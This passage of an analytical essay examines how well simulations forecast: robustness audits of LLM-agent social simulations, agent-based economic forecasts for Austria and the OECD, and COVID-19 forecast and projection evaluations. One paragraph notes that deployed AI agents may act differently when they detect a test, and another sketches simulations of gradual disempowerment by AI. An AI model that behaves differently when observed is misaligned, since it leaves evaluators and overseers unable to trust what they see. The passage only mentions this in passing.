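The follow-up also rewrote the agents' personas from bullet points to sentences. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but targeted the same agent only 55% of the time. The echo chamber became noticeably weaker. A check of action types alone would have missed the change.

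### Stronger claims need stronger audits

Ye and colleagues propose an audit scheme called TRAILS (*Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations*). It separates changes in how a simulation is presented to the language model, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions, from changes in the simulation itself, such as the choice of language model, the network or the number of agents.

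How much of a simulation a modeller should vary depends on the claim. Someone who uses a simulation to suggest hypotheses needs to show only that the result doesn't depend on one particular prompt, run or language model. A claim about why something happens also requires varying the agents' memory, how they interact and their environment. Claims about a policy's effects need the broadest audit, especially if the stakes are high.

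The modeller should state the claim and decide what would count against it before looking at the results. If the result changes with the network, it may still hold for some networks. If it changes with the layout of a persona description, it depends on the implementation, because the layout doesn't represent anything about people. Ye and colleagues applied this test to their own work and concluded that GPT-5.2's apparently stable cooperation depended on the implementation. They judged the evidence on whether echo chambers formed "inconclusive", because they had measured changes in strength, which didn't settle whether the result met a specified criterion for an echo chamber.

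One objection is cost. Larooij and Törnberg consider a fairly simple simulation in which 100 agents each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps. That takes 100,000 calls to the language model, which cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1 at June 2025 prices. Estimating Sobol indices for ten inputs takes 12,000 runs, which would cost $60,000 or $1.2 million. Ye and colleagues reply that modellers don't have to test everything, but should start with the details most likely to affect their claim and report what they left out. This is sensible, but it means the strongest claims will often be too expensive to support.

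Passing an audit also doesn't make a simulation accurate. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the agents remained too rational however much the researchers told them about the participants. A result that depends on this bias could stay the same under every change of layout and still be wrong about people. Ye and colleagues accept that only separate evidence about human behaviour can show whether a simulation is accurate.

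### Standing in for people or for AI agents

So far, the language models have stood in for people. In simulations of AI risk, many of the actors are AI agents, so the simulated agent may be the same software as the real one. If a company runs its purchasing agent on GPT-5.2, a researcher with access to the agent's instructions and tools can run a copy, and the copy doesn't need to behave like a human.

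The effect of layout is an artefact in a simulation of people, but it is a real finding when the subject is AI agents, because two companies that give their agents the same instructions in different layouts may get very different behaviour. In Ye and colleagues' two-agent games, each agent also learned from its prompt that its opponent was another language model with the same kind of prompt. A player that expects its opponent to reason as it does has a reason to cooperate that it would lack against a stranger. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about AI agents than about people.

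A simulation can be inaccurate even if it runs the same software as the deployed agents. Those agents have their own instructions, memories and tools, which outsiders often can't see, and an update can suddenly change their behaviour. They may also act differently when there are signs of a test. Li and Tao stress that results often depend on the environment, including what each agent can see, the order in which agents act and which actions are rewarded. Even an exact copy of a purchasing agent will produce the wrong prices in an unrealistic market. Researchers can compare simulated networks with real ones, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only. They can't do this for AI systems that don't exist yet, and using today's models to represent them is an extrapolation.

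Many questions about AI risk involve both AI agents and people. In a simulation of gradual disempowerment, AI agents might offer to take over decisions, and simulated voters, managers and officials would accept, refuse or later change their minds. Copies of real AI agents could make the AI behavior realistic, but the human behavior would still depend on how well language models imitate people. Games in which language models play governments or companies racing to build advanced AI have the same limitation.

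A simulated official may also accept an AI adviser's recommendation too readily if the same language model plays both roles. A modeller can test for this by using different language models for the two roles. A better test would be to have real people play the officials in some runs, as Farmer suggests for agent-based models in general, and compare how often real and simulated officials hand over a decision and how often they take it back.

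## The forecasting record in economics

The best evidence for a forecasting model is a record of correct forecasts, whether written rules or language models control its agents. Economics is a good place to look for such a record, because governments publish output and price figures every quarter and economists have simple baseline forecasts to compare a model's against.

### A challenge with no winner

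In *Predicting Social Systems*, Edmonds, Polhill and Hales (2019) challenged other social simulators to provide documented cases, from anyone's published work, in which a simulation had predicted some aspect of a complex social system. According to a later follow-up, only one person had offered a possible example, and it explained existing data. A literature search had also found no convincing prediction made before the event.

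Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, argue that complexity is not the main obstacle to prediction. In one of their thought experiments, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule must give an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some of the rules produce very intricate patterns, but someone who had recorded a pattern and lost the program could test all 256 rules against the record and run the matching one forward. The search would take impossibly long for a realistic model, but this practical barrier doesn't prove that prediction can't be done.

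They see a more serious problem in "wicked" systems, which produce new kinds of actors and rules as they develop. Past data can't reveal the rules for a kind of actor that doesn't exist yet, and they consider prediction in such systems futile beyond the very short term. In other complex systems they would accept less than a precise forecast, since a model that only rules out some outcomes is useful to anyone who hopes for or fears those outcomes. If they are right, agent-based models should forecast best over short periods in which the actors and institutions stay the same.

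### A simulated Austria

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, put this to a serious test. Their model of Austria has one simulated agent for each of the country's nearly nine million people, as well as firms in 62 industries, a government and a bank. They started it in each of the 39 quarters from early 2010 to autumn 2019, ran it 500 times for up to three years ahead, and compared the average with what happened. They did the same with four standard methods:

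- An autoregression predicts a variable's growth next quarter from its growth this quarter.
- A vector autoregression does this for several variables at once, so that each can depend on the others. Theirs used eight, including GDP, inflation, exports and interest rates.
- An error-correction model adds long-run relationships between the variables.
- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard type at central banks, assumes that households and firms plan ahead as well as they can and that outside shocks disturb the economy.

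The table gives each method's typical error in forecasting GDP, in per cent, calculated from the published errors and percentage differences. The measure is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Method | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
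| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the vector autoregression, but a plain autoregression, which uses only past GDP, did just as well. The agent-based model's GDP forecasts did not differ significantly from those of either method at any horizon, and the error-correction model had the lowest error throughout. Poledna and colleagues' claim that their model can "compete" with the standard ones is fair.

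The simulated households and firms predict growth and inflation with a simple autoregression, which may partly explain why the whole model forecasts about as well as an autoregression does. The test used 39 starting points, but the forecasts overlap and the test years contain only three separate three-year periods, so even a big difference in long-range accuracy could be luck.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the researchers used final, revised statistics, and Austria's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, come out four to five years late. The researchers acknowledge this and say they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy.

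In another test, they gave the models the actual paths of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year error in GDP fell from about 3% to 1.3%, and the autoregression's fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. So more than half of each model's error came from not knowing these three variables, which the agent-based model does not explain.

Such a detailed model is attractive mainly because it can also forecast single industries, but the accuracy of these forecasts was uneven. Its error for construction one quarter ahead was 24% lower than a vector autoregression's, while its error for real estate three years ahead was almost four times the vector autoregression's. Poledna and colleagues blame the real estate error on the way rents are estimated in national accounts.

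### From one country to 38

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) extended the Austrian model and applied it to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They added a housing market, more varied households, and firms that sometimes plan to produce more than their current resources allow. They made forecasts from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017, again for up to three years ahead.

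Their errors for GDP were 38% to 63% lower than those of an autoregression, depending on the horizon and the calibration method. For inflation, consumption and investment, they were 35% to 75% lower. They also ran the original model, with Poledna's help, on the same 38 countries. Its errors for GDP were 3% to 12% higher than the autoregression's, though its errors for investment were about 30% lower. This replication confirms that the original model forecasts GDP about as well as a simple baseline.

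The new model's large advantage is harder to interpret. Poledna and colleagues averaged their 500 runs before scoring them, while Wiese and colleagues scored each of 1,000 runs separately and took the median. A method whose runs scatter widely does badly when each run is scored separately, even if their average is accurate, so the margins in the two papers are not comparable. Wiese and colleagues also took the median over countries and starting dates, which hides how bad the worst forecasts were. They chose to calibrate the seven parameters that seemed to improve the forecasts most. If they judged that improvement on the test years, the test was not fully out-of-sample.

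It is also unclear how much the interactions between agents contributed. The model lets firms adjust their growth forecasts to their own circumstances, and their prices to their own demand and costs, but Wiese and colleagues selected settings that switched off all of these adjustments in every country.

Farmer, a co-author, was more cautious a year later. He wrote that agent-based models of whole economies can match mainstream ones, but whether they can do better "remains an open question". His team was still comparing its model with stronger statistical methods.

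*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) presents a newer and much simpler model, which simulates about 2,000 workers and uses one input–output table to forecast the following year's growth. In five years without a crisis, its forecasts for Austria missed by 0.42 percentage points on average, slightly less than the 0.48 of WIFO, an Austrian research institute. But nobody knows in advance which years will be free of crises. Over all nine years, *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) gives average errors of 1.22 points for the model, 1.15 for the European Commission and 0.91 for WIFO.

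Jaraiz also reports clear failures. His model overestimated annual growth by about 2.8 percentage points in France and 3.7 in Germany. German growth averaged less than 2% in those years, so a forecast of no growth would have been more accurate.

### Two lockdown forecasts

The most impressive single forecast came during the pandemic. On 8 May 2020, Anton Pichler, Farmer and their colleagues predicted that the lockdown would cut the UK's GDP by 21.5% in the second quarter. Farmer gives the eventual figure as 22.1%. They made the forecast in four steps:

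1. They estimated how many people in each industry could not work. For this they used data on how close together people in each occupation work and on who could work from home, and an Italian list of critical industries.
2. They took the likely fall in demand for each industry's products from a 2006 US government study of a flu epidemic.
3. They asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could do without for two months. A steelworks needs iron, coke and energy, for example, but can manage without the restaurant company that runs its canteen.
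4. They simulated the economy day by day. Each industry produced as usual unless it ran short of workers, customers or essential supplies, and any shortage then spread to the industries that bought from it.

The forecast was right in total, and it was also reasonably good for individual industries and for the course of the main economic indicators over the following year. Farmer admits to some luck but found that the forecast had mostly succeeded for the right reasons. The third step was essential, because industries mostly kept going without the supplies they could spare.

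However, when the team made this forecast, the lockdown was already in force and the quarter was more than a third over. The team predicted how a known shock would spread, which is easier than predicting the shock. The forecast is the best in this literature, but it relied little on simulated behaviour. Farmer concedes that the model is in a sense not agent-based, since nobody in it makes decisions. It is closer to a network model, in which shortages pass along the links between industries.

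Poledna and colleagues made a similar forecast for Austria in April 2020. They predicted that GDP would fall by slightly more than 6% that year, and it fell by 6.6%. They, too, drew the size of the shock from outside the model, using unemployment data from March and a consultancy's scenario for trade. They assumed a single lockdown lasting until mid-May, but Austria locked down again in November, so some of the accuracy was probably luck.

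Safar (2026) writes in *DSGE and Agent-Based Models in Monetary Policy Analysis* that the Austrian model outperformed the standard ones at forecasting crises. The paper by Poledna and colleagues does not support this, because their comparison with other models ends in 2019 and they did not run those models on the pandemic.

### Why central banks use the method and most economists don't

Several central banks use agent-based models even though these models don't clearly forecast better than conventional ones. The Bank of England worked with Farmer and others to simplify and develop the model of the Washington DC housing market, and used the result for advice on lending policy. It particularly wanted to evaluate limits on the size of mortgages relative to a borrower's income or the value of the house. Safar reports that central banks in Denmark, Italy and Hungary later adapted the Bank's model.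 The Bank of Canada uses an agent-based model of the whole economy alongside conventional models when it sets interest rates.

Agent-based models suit housing because a limit on mortgages affects some households and not others, which a model with one average household can't show. Housing supply and demand can also be far apart for long periods. At times during the bubble of the 2000s, Washington had more than ten buyers for every seller, and after the crash the reverse was true.

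The test of the Washington model was also demanding in one respect, because its builders set the parameters from micro-data, without looking at the price series they hoped to reproduce, and then ran the model for 13 years from 1997. *Economic World Model* (2026), a paper that applies such tests to another simulated economy, calls this a fixed-origin forecast. It shows how errors build up, because the forecast doesn't restart from fresh data at each date. The simulated bubble peaked too early and rose a little too high, but it resembled the real one.

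But the builders gave the model the actual interest rates, migration and lending standards for each year. Nobody in 1997 knew how far lending standards would loosen, and in the model, this loosening was the main cause of the bubble. The test therefore supports an explanation of the bubble but doesn't show that the model could have forecast it.

That may be enough for a central bank, which can set lending limits itself and wants to know what would follow. But, as Lucas argued, good forecasts under existing policy are little evidence of what would happen under a new one. In an illustration by Safar, a one-point rise in interest rates causes a recession of 3.0% in a small DSGE model and 4.8% in a simple agent-based one. The difference shows that the choice of model can change the advice, but not which model is right, because both are stylised.

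Academic economists have been much less receptive. Farmer says that US economics departments employ essentially no agent-based modellers and that the leading journals almost never publish their work. This is partly because of the old objection that the models have arbitrary rules and too many parameters. There are also practical obstacles. The Washington model had 13 authors, which is unusual in economics, and Farmer complains that his field needs money to prove its worth but can't get it without having already done so. Farmer is an advocate of agent-based models and co-founded a company that builds them.

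The economists' caution is reasonable on the evidence so far, most of which shows agent-based models forecasting about as well as conventional ones. Conventional models also start from what people want, so economists can use them to estimate whether a policy leaves people better off by their own standards. Economists have little reason to give that up for a new method that forecasts equally well.

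### What made the successes possible

Even in economics, data are scarce. Farmer counts only about 300 quarters since the Second World War, and one of his students found that the standard series for calibrating models of whole economies contain about 500 bytes of information, roughly as much as a short paragraph of text. The successful models overcame this scarcity by using detailed records of firms, households and industries. They also had other advantages, most of which a modeller of AI risk would lack.

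| What helped | In the economic tests | For AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regular measurement | Official statistics record GDP every quarter | No agreed series measures how much influence people have |
| Repeated trials | 39 starting quarters in one test, and 38 countries in another | A shift to a society run largely by AI has no earlier cases |
| Bookkeeping | Every sale is someone else's purchase, which limits what a model can produce | The same holds for money, computer chips and electricity, but not for political influence |
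| Stable actors | Firms, households and banks stayed much the same for three years | New kinds of actor may appear, and an update can change existing AI agents overnight |
| A known shock | The lockdowns had begun before the forecasts | The timing and size of advances in AI are part of what people want to predict |

Some questions about AI are much more like the economic cases. A modeller could forecast how the automation of customer service will affect employment in each industry over the next year, publish the forecast, and check whether it was closer to the official figures than an autoregression's forecast. After a few years, a government would know whether to use the model when planning for job losses, but it would have learned very little about whether people would keep their political influence.

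## The forecasting record in the COVID-19 pandemic

Economists can test a model on a few dozen quarters of data, but epidemic modellers had new death counts from every US state each week during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dozens of teams publicly forecast these counts before anyone knew them. Imperial College's figure of about half a million deaths in Great Britain, one of the most influential simulation results of recent times, can't be scored in the same way because it assumed that the country did nothing to stop the virus. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for US health departments, tells readers to distinguish forecasts of what will happen from conditional projections like Imperial's, and the two need different kinds of test.

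### Forecasts scored week by week

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts in a common format. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. They included the 28 models with eligible forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Two of these were the Hub's own, a no-change baseline centred on the previous week's deaths and an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts.

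Each team had to give ranges with probabilities as well as a central estimate. The weighted interval score, which Cramer and colleagues used, rewards narrow ranges but penalises those that miss. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that between 40 and 60 people will die. If 50 die, the score is 20, the width of the range. If 30 die, which is 10 below the range, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. Lower scores are better. The full score combines the scores for 11 such ranges with the error of the central estimate. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

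The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. Of the 26 models from outside the Hub or its ensemble, 17 beat the baseline, three of them by only 1% or 2%. The best model's error was 37% lower than the baseline's, and the worst model's was more than three times the baseline's. Northeastern University's GLEAM, a network model in which infections travel between places along air routes and commuting links, had 23% less error than the baseline. A time-series model from Carnegie Mellon University had 22% less, so simulating the links gave no obvious advantage.

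Most teams were also overconfident. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The ensemble's ranges did so 90% of the time, but three models' ranges did so only about a third of the time.

Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. The baseline's accuracy fell even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise.

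That weakness also appeared in the short-term forecasts. Models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Case forecasts were worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time during the growth of three major waves, and *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of case models were no more accurate than a forecast of no change. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks, so current case counts help predict them. Forecasters have no equally good early indicator for cases.

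The ensemble did best because, from July 2020, it took the median of the teams' forecasts, which limits the effect of any one bad model. If five models forecast 80, 90, 100, 110 and 400 deaths and 105 people die, the median of 100 is much closer than the mean of 156. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. The best individual model did almost as well overall, but nobody could have known in 2020 which model that would be. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that most of the models share, and the ensemble also lagged when deaths rose or fell quickly.

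### The half-million deaths that nobody could check

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9, used CovidSim to compare policies for Great Britain and the United States. They released it on 16 March 2020. The main assumptions were:

- At the start, each infected person infects 2.4 others. This came from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and the researchers also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.
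- About 0.9% of infected people die and 4.4% need hospital treatment. Of those in hospital, 30% need critical care, and half of the people in critical care die.
- When someone falls ill, 70% of households comply with isolation of the patient and 50% with quarantine of the whole household.
- If the government asks everyone to keep their distance, contacts fall by 25% at work and by 75% outside home, school and work, but rise by 25% at home.

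The table gives the results for Great Britain with a reproduction number of 2.4. The results for the last two policies are ranges because they depend on how many intensive-care cases trigger distancing and closures.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s, for a few months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
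| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone, switched on and off for two years | 85,000 to 98,000 | About twice capacity |
| The same, plus school and university closures | 8,700 to 39,000 | Within capacity |

The corresponding figure for the United States with no measures was 2.2 million deaths.

An agent-based model was hardly necessary to produce the headline number. With a reproduction number of 2.4, the simple epidemic equation used earlier to illustrate equifinality gives 88% of people infected. If 0.9% of them die in a population of 65 million, that is about 515,000 deaths. The close match is partly luck, since only 81% of people caught the virus in CovidSim, but any reasonable model with these two inputs would have projected a frightening number of deaths. Simulating homes, schools and workplaces mattered for the other rows of the table, because it let the researchers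 compare measures that affect different kinds of contact.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy. They said they had reached this view for the UK only in the previous few days, after new data from Italy and the UK doubled the estimated demand for intensive care and the health service became more certain about how many beds it could add. The advice therefore changed largely because the inputs had improved. The government introduced advisory restrictions on the day of the report and a mandatory lockdown a week later. A study using a different model, summarised in the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, supported the same conclusion. It projected 350,000 UK deaths without measures, about a third fewer than Ferguson and colleagues had, but also found that the country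 would need lockdowns for much of the following year to keep demand within hospital capacity.

The figure of 510,000 deaths applied only if nobody acted, which was described in the report as unlikely. People and governments did act, so the actual death toll can neither confirm nor refute the figure. Critics nevertheless cited it later as a failed forecast. Even the scenario in the last row of the table is hard to score, because Ferguson and colleagues noted that it stopped short of a full lockdown that also kept people from going to work.

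Re-runs with later data can't settle the matter either. Rice and colleagues matched British deaths well by raising the reproduction number, but they chose the higher number after the deaths had occurred, so the match was a fit and not a successful prediction.

Sweden is the nearest thing to a test without a lockdown. Applying the same rough arithmetic to its 10 million people gives about 80,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour, and halving that, as the second row of the table does for Britain, gives 40,000. Sweden recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by the end of August 2020. But Sweden banned large gatherings and moved teaching online for older students, many people kept their distance voluntarily, and the epidemic had not run its course by August, so the gap doesn't show that Imperial was wrong about the virus. It does show that having no lockdown is very different from having no change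 in behaviour. Subtracting actual deaths from 510,000 therefore greatly overestimates what the British lockdown achieved.

A better comparison is between Sweden and an estimate of what would have happened there under a lockdown. Economists have made such estimates by building an artificial Sweden from a weighted mix of countries that did lock down, with weights chosen so that its epidemic matched Sweden's before the lockdowns. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* repeats such studies with several measures of the epidemic. It argues that one measure alone can mislead, and that a result is much stronger when several agree. The method works without rules for how people behave, but only if there are countries similar enough to Sweden to compare.

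### Judging the scenario and the model separately

A projection can be inaccurate because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about the scenario's consequences. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, made it possible to examine both sources of error. In each round, its organisers usually specified four scenarios by combining two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

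In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked the scenarios against later data. They could do this for 19 of the uncertain factors, and in 14 cases the truth mostly lay between the two levels the scenarios had assumed. But unanticipated new variants invalidated the assumptions of 7 of the 14 published rounds. These variants arrived on average 22 weeks into the projection period, and five of those weeks had typically passed between fixing the scenarios and publishing the results. Omicron made one round obsolete before its results were published.

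The evaluation included only the scenarios closest to reality and excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. In these, the ensemble's error was lower than that of a no-change forecast by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical individual model.

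Changes of direction were much harder to project. The ensemble correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and it caught only 24% of the increases. It missed the timing and size of the Delta wave in 2021 even though the scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people became less cautious during the early summer lull. For the first Omicron wave, early data from South Africa helped the organisers choose good scenarios, and the projections were accurate for three months.

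The most revealing check tested whether the scenarios closest to reality also produced the most accurate projections. This should have been true if the models were sound, but it held in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that some of the accurate projections were right for the wrong reasons. Choosing the closest scenarios afterwards also gives the projections a slight advantage over ordinary forecasts. Even so, this method is much more informative than comparing a single projection with the outcome and arguing about what caused the difference.

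### How many lives did lockdowns save?

Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so estimates of lives saved must take that number from a model. The most famous estimate came from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London in 2020. They estimated that restrictions in 11 European countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths by early May, according to the university's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. They also estimated that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%, with an uncertainty range of 75% to 87%. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state used the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

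The model inferred past infections from deaths. It represented the reproduction number in each country as

R(t) = R₀ × exp(−α₁I₁ − α₂I₂ − …),

where each I is 1 while a measure, such as a school closure, is in force and 0 otherwise, and each α is the strength of that measure. The equation has no term for people who stay at home because the news frightens them. With no measures in force, R stays at R₀, so the model credits government measures with any voluntary change that happened at about the same time. The 3.1 million therefore answers a question much like the one behind Imperial's 510,000, with behaviour frozen as it was before the pandemic.

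A different problem with the 81% estimate is that it is hard to tell from death counts which measure reduced R, because most governments introduced their measures within a couple of weeks and deaths follow infections after a long and variable delay. Suppose that R falls from 3.8 to 0.7 while three measures come into force a few days apart. One measure could have cut it by 82%, or each of the three could have cut it by 43%. Both explanations imply similar death counts. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* points out that Flaxman's team dealt with this ambiguity by assuming in advance that a few large changes were more likely than several small ones. Their model also prevented R from changing after lockdown. These assumptions favour the explanation in which one measure caused nearly all of the fall in R.

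Sweden was a difficult case for the Imperial model because deaths there declined without a lockdown. The version published in *Nature* gave the last measure in each country an extra effect of its own. Researchers in Sweden reran the original code and reported in the same journal that the model's estimated effect of banning public events was a 71% cut in transmission in Sweden but less than 2% in the other ten countries. The model attributed most of the reduction to whichever measure came last, and small changes in definition could alter which one that was. For example, Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the date of the public events ban.

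The critics accepted that the restrictions had reduced the spread, but argued that the data could not show how much each one had contributed. Flaxman's team had already conceded this for every measure except lockdown, but the Swedish result makes that exception hard to defend. The narrow range around 81% reflected uncertainty within one model, and a reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty about the effect of lockdowns.

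The estimated number of lives saved also depends on the model's structure. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper that opposes lockdowns, cites a model in which people differ in how easily they catch the virus or how many contacts they have. The epidemic slows sooner in this model because the people most likely to catch the virus catch it early. The model estimated 132,400 lives saved instead of 3.1 million and reportedly fitted the data better. The better fit doesn't prove that the lower estimate is right, but because the two differ 23-fold, neither is a good basis for judging the policy.

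### The UK Inquiry's 23,000

The same difficulty arose in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions during the pandemic. According to the Inquiry, modelling showed that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. NDTV's *UK's Covid lockdown delay led to 23,000 excess deaths* reports that the Inquiry also said a lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if the government had introduced restrictions sooner. The Inquiry's own summary, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, rejects the criticism that the 23 March lockdown was a mistake.

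Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, traces the 23,000 figure to Ferguson's team and equates it to a 48% reduction in deaths. She reports that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had refused to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality.

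An earlier lockdown would plausibly have reduced deaths, because acting earlier against a fast-growing epidemic prevents infections. The size of the reduction depends on how infections were changing between 16 and 23 March. If later deaths are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown starts, a 48% reduction implies that infections roughly doubled during that week. But the government had already advised people on 16 March to avoid contact. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories* reconstructs infections from deaths without Flaxman's step changes, and its results suggest that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown began. If so, making the rules mandatory a week earlier would probably have had a smaller benefit than estimated. The period also ends on 1 July, so the figure doesn't separate deaths prevented from deaths postponed to a later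 wave.

Heneghan and Jefferson are therefore right about the wording. The calculation was useful, and a fair summary of it would have been "about 23,000 fewer deaths, if advice alone did little to slow the spread."

### Had forecasting failed?

By the summer of 2020, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner had concluded that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. They expected forecasting to continue, and wanted modellers to forecast whole ranges of outcomes, re-examine models in light of their performance, and weigh the harm done by lockdowns as well as by the virus. The Forecast Hub later did the first two.

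The main correction in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is that only some of the forecasting failed, and later evaluations support this. Forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead were useful, especially when combined, while forecasts of cases and turning points were often poor.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) gave a more radical reply in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, arguing that both the forecasters and their critics were asking for the wrong thing. Deaths from pandemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the total, so averages of past events provide very little information. They calculated that, for one common fat-tailed distribution, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution.

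Uncertainty about the growth rate makes forecasting even harder. Suppose that 100 people have a virus and infections grow by about 20% a day, compounded continuously. After 30 days there will be about 40,000 infections. If the true rate is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, there will be about 9,000 or 181,000, an average of 95,000. Symmetrical uncertainty about the growth rate therefore more than doubles the expected number of infections.

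Taleb and colleagues conclude that uncertainty strengthens the case for acting early, while action still requires little sacrifice. Ioannidis had warned in March 2020 that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues reply that a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off, and that the Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. They restrict this argument to risks that multiply and can threaten a whole system.

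This is a good argument against waiting for a precise forecast, and it would have justified minor precautions in January or February 2020. It gives much less guidance once the precautions are burdensome. A government considering 18 months of intermittent distancing needs to know roughly what each measure achieves and when it can stop. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) later argued, correctly, that protecting the public doesn't involve precise point forecasts. But somebody still has to judge which of many conceivable disasters are likely enough to deserve a burdensome response, and that judgement is a rough forecast even if nobody writes it down.

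### Projections that change what they describe

People who read a frightening projection may act to prevent it. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends the early models on this ground, arguing that predictions, behaviour and the epidemic develop together. Taleb and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the wrong test for a forecast that causes people to respond. They cite the US official Anthony Fauci, who said in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day, and read his statement as a warning about what could happen if nothing were done.

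A forecast's accuracy can conflict with its usefulness when people react to it. Suppose that 100,000 people will die if nobody reacts, and that every 10 deaths in a published forecast lead people to take precautions that prevent 6. A forecast of 100,000 then leads to 40,000 deaths, and a forecast of 40,000 leads to 76,000. Only a forecast of 62,500 comes true, but it leads to 22,500 more deaths than the forecast of 100,000.

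In some cases no published forecast can be right, because the government responds to it. Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people without a lockdown and 10,000 with one, and the government locks down only if the forecast is above 50,000 deaths. Any forecast above 50,000 then leads to 10,000 deaths, and any forecast of 50,000 or below leads to 100,000. The modeller can still correctly project the deaths under each policy, which is a good reason to publish conditional projections when a government is likely to respond.

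Modellers can excuse any failed projection by saying that people reacted to it. This defence is credible only if the modeller said in advance what would happen under different reactions, and if data on movement or contacts show that people did react. Parts of a projection can also be tested whatever the government does. Report 9 assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%, and that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care. Researchers could check both figures against antibody surveys and hospital records, but they could not check the projection of 510,000 deaths.

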